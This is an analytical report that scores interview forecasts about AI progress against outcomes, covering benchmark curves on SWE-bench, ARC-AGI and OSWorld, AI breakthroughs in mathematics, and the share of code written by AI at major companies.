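Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. They stay near zero for a long time, climb steeply through the middle and flatten near the top. In his June 2024 interview with Chollet, Patel explained that a model can improve a great deal before its score rises much. On a set of coding problems, a model might at first find the right answer once in a thousand attempts, then once in a hundred, then once in ten. Each step is a tenfold improvement, but with one attempt per problem, the model's score goes from about 0% to 1% to 10%. One or two further improvements take it most of the way to 100%.

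The usual equation for such a curve is the logistic:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here p is the score as a fraction, t is the date, t₀ is the date at which the score reaches 50%, and k determines how fast the score rises. The curve is easier to understand through the odds, p ÷ (1 − p), which is the number of tasks solved divided by the number failed. On a logistic curve the odds grow by the same factor every month, even when the percentage barely changes.

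A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, from 1 to 49 to 1 to 24. A rise from 10% to 20% multiplies them by 2.25, from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4. The two rises are nearly the same amount of progress and should take about the same time, although one adds two points and the other ten. The same factor of 2.25 would take a model from 50% to 69%, but would take a model at 90% only to 95%. People who judge progress by percentage points will therefore think that a field has stalled at low scores, sped up suddenly in the middle, and stalled again at high scores.

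In this equation, the rise Amodei cited, from 3% to 50% in ten months, multiplies the odds by 32. At that pace, the score would have reached 90% a little more than six months later. He allowed twelve months, but it took seventeen. The change of test in 2024 probably explains part of the gap, because it made the early pace look faster than it was. Faulty tasks explain some more, since they flatten the curve before it reaches 100%. Forecasters in a 2025 survey also predicted scores that were too high on this benchmark, and some of them had reasoned that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve.

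Scores also rose much less smoothly than the equation predicts. The best Verified score rose six points in the six months to February 2026, and then a single model added thirteen. Someone fitting a curve in February would have concluded that scores could rise little above about 81%.

### Chollet's forecast for ARC-AGI

Scores on ARC-AGI, the puzzle test that Chollet created, stayed flat for even longer. Each puzzle has a few pairs of small grids of coloured squares, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Chollet designed every puzzle to be new, so that a model couldn't succeed by recalling something from the internet. He said that average people scored about 85%.

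In *Francois Chollet*, Patel asked whether language models would be on track for AGI if the biggest model in a year's time scored 80%. Chollet said he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would do so within the year, but added, "Maybe it could happen. I'm not saying it's not going to happen." He gave no percentage, but "pretty skeptical" implies he thought it less likely than not, so his forecast is that no language model would reach 80% by June 2025.

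He had good reason for doubt. The best result at the time was about 35%, from a small model built by Jack Cole. He had trained it on millions of artificial puzzles, and it trained further on each test puzzle before answering. Chollet said that without this extra training, such a model got 1 or 2%. The large commercial models did little better. In a comment quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet noted that the GPT series had taken four years to go from 0% to 5%.

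OpenAI's o3 passed 80% six months after the interview. ARC Prize, which runs the test, announced the result on 20 December 2024 in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The model scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power.

Chollet's forecast was wrong. Patel had asked about the biggest model anyone had, with no limit on cost and no requirement that the public could use it. Those terms weaken the case for leniency, which is that the cheaper run fell short of 80% and that OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025. Chollet didn't argue the point when the result came out, and wrote that all intuition about AI capabilities would "need to get updated".

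Patel's guess was better. He pointed out in the interview that scores on other benchmarks rose slowly and then quickly, and asked why ARC should be any different. Because he only asked a question and gave no date, it does not count as a correct prediction.

Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, was funding a prize for ARC and joined the second part of the interview. He offered $500,000 to the first team to reach 85% under contest rules, which allowed 12 hours on a single modest chip with no internet connection. Knoop didn't expect anyone to do this in 2024, and he was correct. He also expected ARC to "take years to solve". This was true for contestants, but OpenAI, using far more computing power, needed only six months to pass 85%. A grader can't score this claim without knowing whether Knoop meant solving ARC under contest rules or by any means.

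Two harder versions have followed the original benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 came out in early 2025 and uses the same kind of grids. According to ARC Prize, its puzzles combine several rules and need more abstraction. The winning contest entry in 2025 scored 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the results of 4 December 2026, with the best at 91.25%.

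ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with interactive environments where the model has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. In mid-2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 led with 30.2% and the next-best model had 7.8%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* records 62.7% on 3 September with the standard software, at a cost of $26,000. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the first perfect score, by GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal adds that the model needed a special setup to get it, and that the winner of the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 72.56%.

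These later scores don't affect the verdict on a forecast about the 2024 test, but they suggest that the long period of flat scores on ARC-AGI-1 was a poor guide to how long its successors would stay difficult for AI systems.

### Computer use and OSWorld

Computer use means operating ordinary software as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Amodei discussed benchmark results for it with Fridman. He said the aim was human-level reliability and guessed that models would do it very reliably in about a year. Other guests described errands such as booking flights or doing taxes, which depend on reliability over many steps and are hard to compare with a test score.

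The closest standard test is OSWorld, a set of 361 tasks on a Linux computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from 24.5% at the start of 2025 to 72.6% at the end. Amodei's guess can't be scored because his wording sets no exact threshold, though a model that fails more than a quarter of such simple tasks is hard to call very reliable. Anthropic reported 79.6% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. In June, R&D World listed 85.0% for both Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5 on a version named OSWorld-Verified.

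Measured in odds, progress slowed only slightly after 2025. The odds rose about eightfold during 2025, a pace that would multiply them by 2.4 in five months, and they rose by a factor of 2.1 in the next five months. The slowdown looks sharp in percentage points because the score rose 48 points in 2025 and about 12 in the next five months.

That calculation assumes that the test stayed the same, but Epoch AI researcher Greg Burnham notes that a major update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks and that about 10% of them rely on live data from the web. Sources also report different scores for the same model. R&D World gives Mythos Preview 85.4%, nearly six points more than Anthropic's April figure. A model can complete much of OSWorld by typing commands, without using the mouse or looking at a window, so a high score is weaker evidence than it seems that the model can navigate an unfamiliar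 website.

Developers have since begun to move on from the original OSWorld. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it reported computer-use results on OSWorld 2.0, according to Vellum. If a guest had predicted in 2024 that AI would reach 90% "on OSWorld", it would now be unclear which test he meant, as it was with Amodei's prediction about SWE-bench.

### The verdicts

| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Verdict |
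|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, November 2024 | Models will probably score 90% on SWE-bench in another year | November 2025 | At most 80.9% by the deadline; 93.9% in April 2026 | Late, factor 1.4 |
| Amodei, same interview | At least 90% in another ten months | September 2025 | As above | Late, factor 1.7 |
| Amodei, same interview | A score of 90 to 95% will mean AI can do a significant fraction of software engineering alone | None | 95.5% by June 2026; "significant fraction" has no agreed size | Unscoreable |
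| Amodei, same interview | Models will use computers very reliably in about a year | November 2025 | 72.6% on OSWorld at the end of 2025; the wording sets no exact threshold | Unscoreable |
| Chollet, June 2024 | A language model is unlikely to reach 80% on ARC-AGI-1 within a year | June 2025 | o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024, or 75.7% within the cost limit | Miss |
| Knoop, June 2024 | No contest entry will reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1 this year | November 2024 | None did | Hit |
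| Knoop, same interview | ARC will take years to solve | None | Six months for OpenAI; no contest entry passed 85% until December 2026, on ARC-AGI-2 | Unscoreable |

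## Predictions about mathematics and discovery

Interviewers also asked when AI would make new discoveries, as opposed to solving problems with known answers like those in SWE-bench. Their guests gave fewer dates for this, and those dates were much less accurate. SWE-bench scores rose a few months later than Amodei predicted, but AI produced new mathematics years or even decades sooner than most forecasters expected.

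### Amodei's answer in 2023

In August 2023, Patel asked Amodei on the Dwarkesh Podcast why models that had memorised almost everything people have written hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel said that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see that this pointed to a cure.

Amodei agreed that the models had made no big discoveries. He thought this was partly because their skill was "not high enough yet", which scaling would change, but he had no real answer to why knowing so much hadn't helped them more. He thought biology was especially promising, because discoveries there depend on knowing a lot of facts, while a physicist has to think up a formula. He said the models were "just on the cusp" of putting their knowledge together and were only beginning to prove fairly simple theorems.

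The forecast can't be scored because "on the cusp" sets no deadline. He was right that more skill would bring discoveries, but the many that followed were in mathematics rather than biology.

### Tao and Hassabis on the Lex Fridman Podcast

Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician at UCLA, discussed AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2025 (*Transcript for Terence Tao*). Google DeepMind's system had reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. But people had translated the problems into formal language for it, and it had taken far longer than the students. Tao described a fairer contest, with the same time limit and judges for both, and answers in ordinary language. Fridman hoped to see one at the next Olympiad. "It won't happen this IMO," Tao replied. "The performance is not good enough in the time period."

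A month later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal standard (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). Google's system wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the time limit. Tao may only have meant that nobody would organise such a contest in time, but the reason he gave was wrong.

Fridman also asked how long it would take for AI to do half the work on a proof that wins a Fields Medal. Tao answered with a more modest prediction he had already made in print, that by 2026 mathematicians would be collaborating with AI on "actual research-level papers", with AI doing at least some of the computations and checking. The prediction was correct, but it was an easy one, because he added that this had already happened. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In 6%,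 the authors credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

When asked what would really surprise him, Tao said he could see AI "this decade" proposing a meaningful link between two things that people had thought were unrelated. The phrase "I can see", like "may", is too weak to score.

Tao's best-known remark was about the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old question about prime numbers. He called such problems "so far out of reach" and thought this one would first need a breakthrough in another area of mathematics. He was describing what mathematicians knew how to do, and he gave no date for AI at the time. A proof came 17 months later. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

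In July 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, a short timeline, on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). He was vaguer about mathematics, saying that AI might "soon" solve "pretty hard conjectures" and "maybe eventually" a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven worth $1 million each. He thought that coming up with a deep question would be far harder than answering one. He was right about the direction, and AI solved a Millennium Prize problem 14 months after the interview, but "soon" and "eventually" are too vague to score.

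### Schmidt's forecast and Marcus's reply

On 17 July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, appeared on Peter Diamandis's podcast Moonshots. According to a summary, *Moonshots EP 183* (2025), he described a "San Francisco consensus" that AI would produce world-class mathematicians and programmers within one to two years. He was partly reporting other people's views, but in the transcript from Moonshots (2025) he also says, "This math thing is going to happen." The next day, Fortune (2025) quoted a LinkedIn post with a longer timeline, which predicted specialised "AI savants in every field within five years".

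In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) names Schmidt as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics, and says Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July forecast "pure fantasy". Todd doesn't say where either man was speaking, and for Marcus's words he links to someone else's post on X. The Moonshots interview matches the forecast's month and subject, but Schmidt also wrote about the consensus in Forbes, as the mathematics blog Silicon Reckoner mentions. Marcus could have been responding to either the interview or the article, and he may not have made the remark in an interview.

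The one-to-two-year forecast runs until July 2027. If a world-class mathematician is someone who proves world-class theorems, the forecast came true by October 2026 and Marcus was wrong. If the term also includes choosing good problems and building new theories, the forecast is still undecided.

### The Litt–Besiroglu bet

The clearest forecast about AI mathematics was a bet that Tamay Besiroglu proposed to Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. On 9 March 2025, Litt started a thread on X mocking AI hype. In the discussion that followed, he said models would probably be doing high-quality research in the next couple of decades. Besiroglu thought it would happen sooner.

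Besiroglu (2025) set out the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. He would win if, by March 2030, the best AI models could write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. They would have to do this autonomously, without detailed mathematical guidance, using no more than $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt would judge the result.

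Besiroglu staked $250, and Litt agreed to pay three times as much if he lost, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. Those odds imply a probability. If p is the chance that AI succeeds, Litt expects to profit only when

250 × (1 − p) > 750 × p

which means p must be below 25%. He thought AI would quite likely help with such a paper by 2030, but was "quite unlikely" to produce one on its own.

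Eleven months later, Litt wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet" (Marginal Revolution, *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026). By August 2026 he had conceded, with more than three years left on the bet. He told Be Giant that no AI paper had yet met the standard, but that he expected one very soon. OpenAI's results that October probably meet the terms, although Litt is the sole judge.

Besiroglu had by far the better sense of how fast AI would improve at mathematics, even though he didn't expect AGI until 2045 or later. People's AGI timelines were evidently a poor guide to what they expected in mathematics.

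### What other forecasters expected

AI researchers as a group did much worse than Litt. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AI to solve an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. That was 21 months after the survey, compared with the forecast of about 29 years, which gives a lateness factor of 0.06.

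Todd himself had given only a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off". Its Brier score is 0.93² = 0.86, and its logarithmic score is about 2.7. Williams reports that even after Navier–Stokes was solved, superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. One was solved within weeks. Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance for 2025, was one of the few who expected a solution too early, by about nine months.

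### What happened

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of expert-level mathematics problems, designed to challenge the best models and with known answers that a program can check. Those models solved about 2% of the problems when Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024. In August 2025, Todd predicted a score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By his account, the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

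Using the S-shaped curve would have helped him. As the success rate rose from 2% to 40% over nearly 14 months, the odds of success grew by a factor of about 33. At that pace, models would have reached 94% around January 2027, only four months later than they did.

New results were harder to extrapolate because for a long time there were so few of them. At the end of 2025, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, AI had solved a few lesser-known open problems, but nothing very hard. In April 2026, no single result was yet "a world-beating breakthrough", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*.

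That changed the next month, when OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Some people still thought the danger to mathematicians was exaggerated. An August article, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, argued that models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". The Navier–Stokes problem was solved a month later.

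On 6 October OpenAI published solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give the details:

- OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on 9% of them.
- It fully solved 63% of the 372, and solved special cases of another 27%.
- 90 were on an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics.
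- Each took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing.
- OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

A single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of OpenAI's new math results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Tim Santens, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had regarded one of the results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, as "complete science fiction".

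The Riemann hypothesis itself followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude. He published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It runs to 17 million lines, and independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs the next day. Nobody yet knows what mathematicians can learn from it. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". It is therefore too early to tell whether Tao was right that a proof would need a breakthrough from another field.

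### Does automatic checking explain the surprise?

The usual explanation for this speed is that computers can check mathematics, which makes the subject well suited to reinforcement learning. But Tao told Fridman that long proofs are harder to check than numerical answers. They must either be written in a formal language such as Lean or be graded by people, and no company could hire enough people to grade billions of attempts.

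Checking also makes unreliable models useful. Tao gave the example of a proof with 20 steps and a 10% chance of a wrong turn at each. The chance of getting through all of them is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or about 12%. If a program can recognise a correct proof, the model can simply try again. Twenty independent attempts would give at least one success about 92% of the time (1 − 0.88²⁰). Greater skill helps just as much. With a 1% chance of error at each step, a single attempt succeeds 82% of the time.

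Checkability is a good reason to expect fast progress in mathematics, but a poor explanation of why forecasters missed it, since they already knew that proofs could be checked. Tao understood the value of checking but was pessimistic because checking long proofs seemed to take so much work. Software has automatic tests too, and Amodei's forecast there was too optimistic. If checkability fully explained the errors, forecasters should have made similar ones in both fields.

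The results also fit the explanation imperfectly. Leech and colleagues found that only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, and only 21% were counterexamples, which are often easier to check than general proofs. According to Limitless' *OpenAI and Google Just Beat the World's Smartest Mathematicians*, Sam Altman credited OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad gold to "general purpose reasoning" rather than to a system built around formal proofs. Automatic checks may still account for most of the improvement from training, but the companies don't publish enough about their methods to settle this.

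Litt gave two other explanations. Before conceding the bet, he told Epoch AI that the main obstacle was the length of the task, and that there was nothing "special about math in this regard". He later said he had overestimated how many human skills a model would need. In his view, models still lacked many of these skills, but their enormous knowledge could make up for the gaps.

One of the October reactions supports the second explanation. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" both relied on a favourite trick of his, borrowed from a distant branch of mathematics, which he had used in a paper with Sabine Braun. Patel had asked Amodei about this kind of connection in 2023. By 2026 the models had gained the skill to use knowledge they already had when Patel asked.

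Many forecasters had treated originality as a separate ability that would come later. Todd says he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Hassabis made a similar distinction, but between solving problems and posing them, and the 2026 results don't contradict him. Most speakers with short timelines didn't forecast mathematics separately. Amodei's prediction of a "country of geniuses in a data center" by 2027 presumably included proving theorems, but his date was for all the capabilities together.

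They may also have misjudged how reliable a model has to be. OpenAI's model made no progress on about 91% of the problems it tried, but its results on the rest were still historic. Mathematicians can tolerate a high failure rate because they can discard ten failed proofs and keep the eleventh, whereas a customer would stop using an AI that booked the right flight only one time in eleven.

### The verdicts

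| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, August 2023 | Models are on the cusp of combining their knowledge into discoveries | None | Many discoveries in 2026, mostly in mathematics | Unscoreable |
| Tao, June 2025 | AI isn't good enough for this year's Olympiad in the time allowed | July 2025 | Two companies reached gold standard | Miss |
| Tao, same interview | AI will collaborate on research-level papers | 2026 | Already true when he said it | Hit |
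| Tao, same interview | AI could propose a surprising and meaningful conjecture | End of the decade | "I can see" commits him to too little | Unscoreable |
| Tao, same interview | The Riemann hypothesis is far out of reach | None | Proved in November 2026 | Unscoreable |
| Hassabis, July 2025 | AI may soon solve pretty hard conjectures, and maybe eventually a Millennium problem | None | Both by September 2026 | Unscoreable |
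| Schmidt, July 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians within one to two years | July 2027 | Hundreds of open problems solved by October 2026 | Hit for proving theorems; open for the whole job |
| Besiroglu, March 2025 (a written bet, for comparison) | AI can write *Annals*-quality number theory papers alone | March 2030 | Litt conceded by August 2026 | Open, but conceded |

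## Predicted share of code written by AI

Outsiders can't measure how much of a company's code AI wrote. Most of the companies that publish figures sell AI, and they don't all count the same thing. People were therefore still arguing in 2026 about the best-known forecast of AI's share of code, which Amodei made in March 2025.

### What the percentages measure

People who argue about AI and programming often confuse five quantities:

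- Share of lines: how much of the text of new programs AI writes, which may include scripts that someone runs once and throws away.
- Share of merged code: how much AI contributes to the code that engineers merge, meaning accept into the shared version that the company relies on.
- Share of whole tasks: how often AI gets from a request to a working result without human help.
- Productivity: how much more useful software each engineer produces.
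- Demand for engineers: how many of them companies still want to employ.

A high share of lines doesn't imply a large gain in productivity. Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them writing code. The other 28 go on deciding what to build, testing, meetings and reviewing colleagues' work. AI then takes over 90% of the lines. Even if those lines cost the engineer no time at all, writing only falls from 12 hours to 1.2, so the same work now takes 29.2 hours. Output per hour rises by a factor of 40 ÷ 29.2, or about 1.4. In general,

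Productivity factor = 1 ÷ (1 − ca + r)

where c is the share of working time that went on writing code, a is the AI's share of the lines, and r is the extra time spent checking the AI's work, as a fraction of the old working week. If checking takes this engineer four hours, r is 0.1 and the factor drops to 1.2. For a tenfold gain, AI would have to take over most of the other 28 hours as well.

AI can also write 90% of the code without replacing any human work. Suppose a team still writes its usual 1,000 lines a week, and AI adds 9,000 lines of charts, small tools and experiments that nobody would have bothered to write before, bringing its share to 90%. If each added line is worth a tenth as much as an ordinary one, the team's weekly output is now worth 1,900 ordinary lines, slightly less than double what it was.

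### Amodei's forecast

On 10 March 2025, Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, interviewed Amodei in front of an audience. Froman asked whether AI would let people do more or leave everyone on the sofa living on a basic income. According to the council's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei replied that programming was one of the areas where AI was improving fastest. He thought that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote "essentially all of the code". The event wasn't a podcast, but this counts as an interview forecast because Amodei later defended it to Patel.

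He immediately added that the "programmer still needs to specify" what the app is for, its overall design, how it should fit with other people's code and whether it is secure. He thought "human productivity will actually be enhanced" as long as AI was bad at these "small pieces". He expected AI to take them over eventually but gave no date.

This context shows that Amodei was predicting who would write the code, not that companies would stop needing programmers. It is less clear whose code he meant. Froman asked about society as a whole, and Amodei's answer didn't mention Anthropic, so the natural reading is that he meant software in general. However, his phrase "what we are finding" suggests that he was generalising from what he saw at his own company. The narrowest reading, and the most favourable to him, is that he meant only Anthropic's code.

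The deadline for AI to be writing 90% of code was 10 September 2025. The twelve-month statement ran to March 2026, but it can't be scored because he said only that it "may" happen.

### Whether it came true at Anthropic

In September 2025, as the deadline arrived, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. He thought people had judged the forecast false because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly".

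Later that month, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* cited and disputed both remarks. Redwood, a research group that works on the risks of AI, estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines Anthropic merged and that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. Redwood thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if all useful code counted, including scripts that ran once, though this share was hard to measure.

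Redwood relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff, which readers can't check. But Amodei's own range started at 70%, and he withdrew the claim about the whole company as soon as Benioff repeated it. The forecast was almost certainly wrong about merged code at its deadline. Redwood expected a reasonable version of it to come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it, not within six months.

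By January 2026 some engineers had stopped writing code by hand. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that AI had written all of his code for more than two months and that he had submitted 22 sets of changes in one day. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Cherny put the figure for the rest of Anthropic at "pretty much 100%", while a company spokesperson put it at 70 to 90%. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name Roon also said he no longer wrote any code. Enthusiasts like these are poor evidence of how much code AI writes on average, and only the top of the spokesperson's range reached the 90% that Amodei had forecast for the previous September.

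Patel raised the subject in February 2026. In Patel's *Dario Amodei*, he pointed out that compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions a computer can run, already "write all the lines of software", so the number of lines says little about productivity. Amodei agreed. He said that 90% of lines had "happened, at least at some places", including Anthropic, but that it was "a very weak criterion". He then described a scale on which it was the lowest step:

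1. AI writes 90% of the lines.
2. AI writes all of them.
3. AI does 90% of software engineering tasks from start to finish, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos.
4. AI does all of today's tasks, while engineers move on to new, higher-level work.
5. Companies need 90% fewer software engineers.

Amodei expected the last step to happen too, but didn't say when.

His defence is fair to only some of his critics. Anyone who took the original forecast to mean mass layoffs had missed his remarks about what programmers would still do. But Redwood's objection was about lines of code, and the forecast still had to meet that criterion by the deadline, even if it was a weak one. He also said he had made the forecast "eight or nine months ago", but it had been eleven. His dating would move the six-month deadline to November or December 2025, when the forecast was closer to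 being true. Speakers often narrow a claim after the fact, but here the original wording supports at least part of the narrower version.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives a more careful figure. It puts Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% in May, up from the low single digits before Claude Code's February 2025 release. According to a footnote, Anthropic's leaders had estimated 90% or more because they included scripts and experimental code. The company also says that its method misses some of Claude's work, and that ordinary software generated some of the lines it doesn't credit to Claude.

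Excluding code generated by ordinary software could raise Claude's share considerably. If Claude wrote 80% of merged lines and ordinary software generated another 11%, people would have written only 9%, and Claude's share of the code written by a person or an AI would be about 90%. Anthropic doesn't say how much of its code is generated automatically. Without that adjustment, Claude's published share was still below 90% after 14 months, a lateness factor of at least 2.3. If scripts and experiments are included and Amodei's own account is right, his forecast came true by February 2026 at the latest, a lateness factor of no more than 1.8.

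### Other AI companies

Google has published the most consistent series of figures. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generated 25% of the company's new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% by the spring of 2026, and engineers reviewed the code. Google was far below the 90% that Amodei predicted within six months and well short of the "essentially all" he predicted within twelve.

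Like benchmark scores, these shares are more useful as odds, which went from 1 to 3, to even, to 3 to 1, tripling each time. The first tripling took about a year and the second about six months. One more would bring the share to 90%, which Google would reach around October 2026 if the recent pace continued. However, three figures are weak evidence for a trend, and Google is an imperfect proxy for a leading AI lab because most of its engineers work on products other than AI.

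The share of code AI writes can be much higher than the share of tasks it completes alone. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that, by Google DeepMind's own figures, AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. OpenAI counted research tasks instead, and reported in November that its agents completed without help 46% of those lasting two to four hours.

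On Amodei's scale, the leading labs were near the top of the first step in late 2026 and a long way from the third. He has made two forecasts of when the third step will be reached. At Davos in January 2026, by Nolan's account, he said the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. That forecast ends in January 2027, and DeepMind's figure makes it look unlikely, at least for that lab. In February 2026 he told Patel that end-to-end coding was one or two years away, which would be February 2028 at the latest.

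### All software, and Krishna's rival forecast

The day after Amodei spoke, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, disagreed with him on stage at the SXSW festival. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, quotes him putting the share at "more like 20-30%", not 90%. Krishna thought AI made sense for some simple uses but not for just as many complicated ones. He was optimistic about programmers' jobs because he expected productive companies to win customers and build more products.

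He didn't give a date in the quoted remarks. If he meant the same few months as Amodei, he was much closer:

- Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI wrote 20 to 30% of the code in some of the company's projects, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*.
- A study in *Science*, which Nolan cites, found that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions from the United States on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It came out in January 2026, so its data describe an earlier period.
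- Sonar, a company that makes tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals. They estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" an average of 42% of their code in 2025, as reported in EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*.

The Sonar figure probably overstates how much code AI wrote, because it includes code that AI only helped with. Even so, it is less than half of what Amodei predicted. But if Krishna meant that AI's share would settle at 20 to 30%, his prediction was already doubtful when he made it. Google's share had passed 25% five months before he spoke, and it reached 75% a year after he spoke.

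Nobody has measured the share for all software in 2026. The blogger John Gruber had saved Amodei's forecast expecting to laugh at it, but a year later, in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), he concluded that 90% "may well be true", or even too low. He argued that people might be writing about as much code as before, while AI added perhaps ten times as much for apps and services that nobody would otherwise have built.

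Gruber had no data for this, but figures from GitHub fit his account. Programmers save their work there in batches called commits. Anthropic notes that GitHub recorded roughly a billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, a pace of about 14 billion a year. If people kept making commits at the 2025 rate and AI caused all the growth, AI would account for at least 13 of every 14 commits, or 93%. But a commit can contain one line or thousands, and ordinary automation makes some commits, so these figures show only that a 90% share is plausible. Even a 90% share in mid-2026 would not make the forecast for September 2025 correct.

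Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a much longer timeline. TechSpot reports that in spring 2025 he expected AI to generate 95% of code within five years. His forecast runs until 2030 and now looks cautious.

### Zuckerberg's two forecasts

Zuckerberg made his first forecast about two hours into a January 2025 episode of *The Joe Rogan Experience*, after Rogan mentioned that AI was learning to code. Zuckerberg said that "probably in 2025" Meta and other companies would have an AI that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer". He expected it to be very expensive to run at first, and said that over time AI engineers would build "a lot of the code" in Meta's apps, including the AI itself. Speak's *#2255* is an automatic transcript with many errors, but its wording of the forecast closely matches the quotation in Fortune (2025).

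Zuckerberg's prediction is hard to judge because he said the AI would "effectively" be a "sort of" mid-level engineer, and didn't say whether he meant the whole job or only writing code. By December 2025, programmers such as Karpathy were handing whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5, which is a reasonable sign that an AI could write code as well as a mid-level engineer. But the job also involves remembering last month's decisions and noticing when a request makes no sense. Zuckerberg was also talking about Meta's own AI, and Anthropic's progress doesn't show that Meta had one as good.

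Zuckerberg made his second forecast in April 2025, and headlines overstated its scope. Patel's interview with him, *Mark Zuckerberg*, is titled "AI will write most Meta code in 18 months". In the transcript, Zuckerberg describes a coding agent and a research agent that Meta was building to advance "Llama research specifically" (Llama is Meta's family of AI models). His forecast that AI would write most of the code in 12 to 18 months covered only "these efforts". They are a small part of Meta's software, and an unusually easy part for AI to take over, because the people working on them were building coding tools for themselves.

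Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* accused Zuckerberg of moving the goalposts between his January and April interviews. The charge is weak because the January forecast was about what an AI would be able to do, while the April one was about how much of a project's code it would write. A company could have a capable but expensive AI engineer well before AI wrote most of its code.

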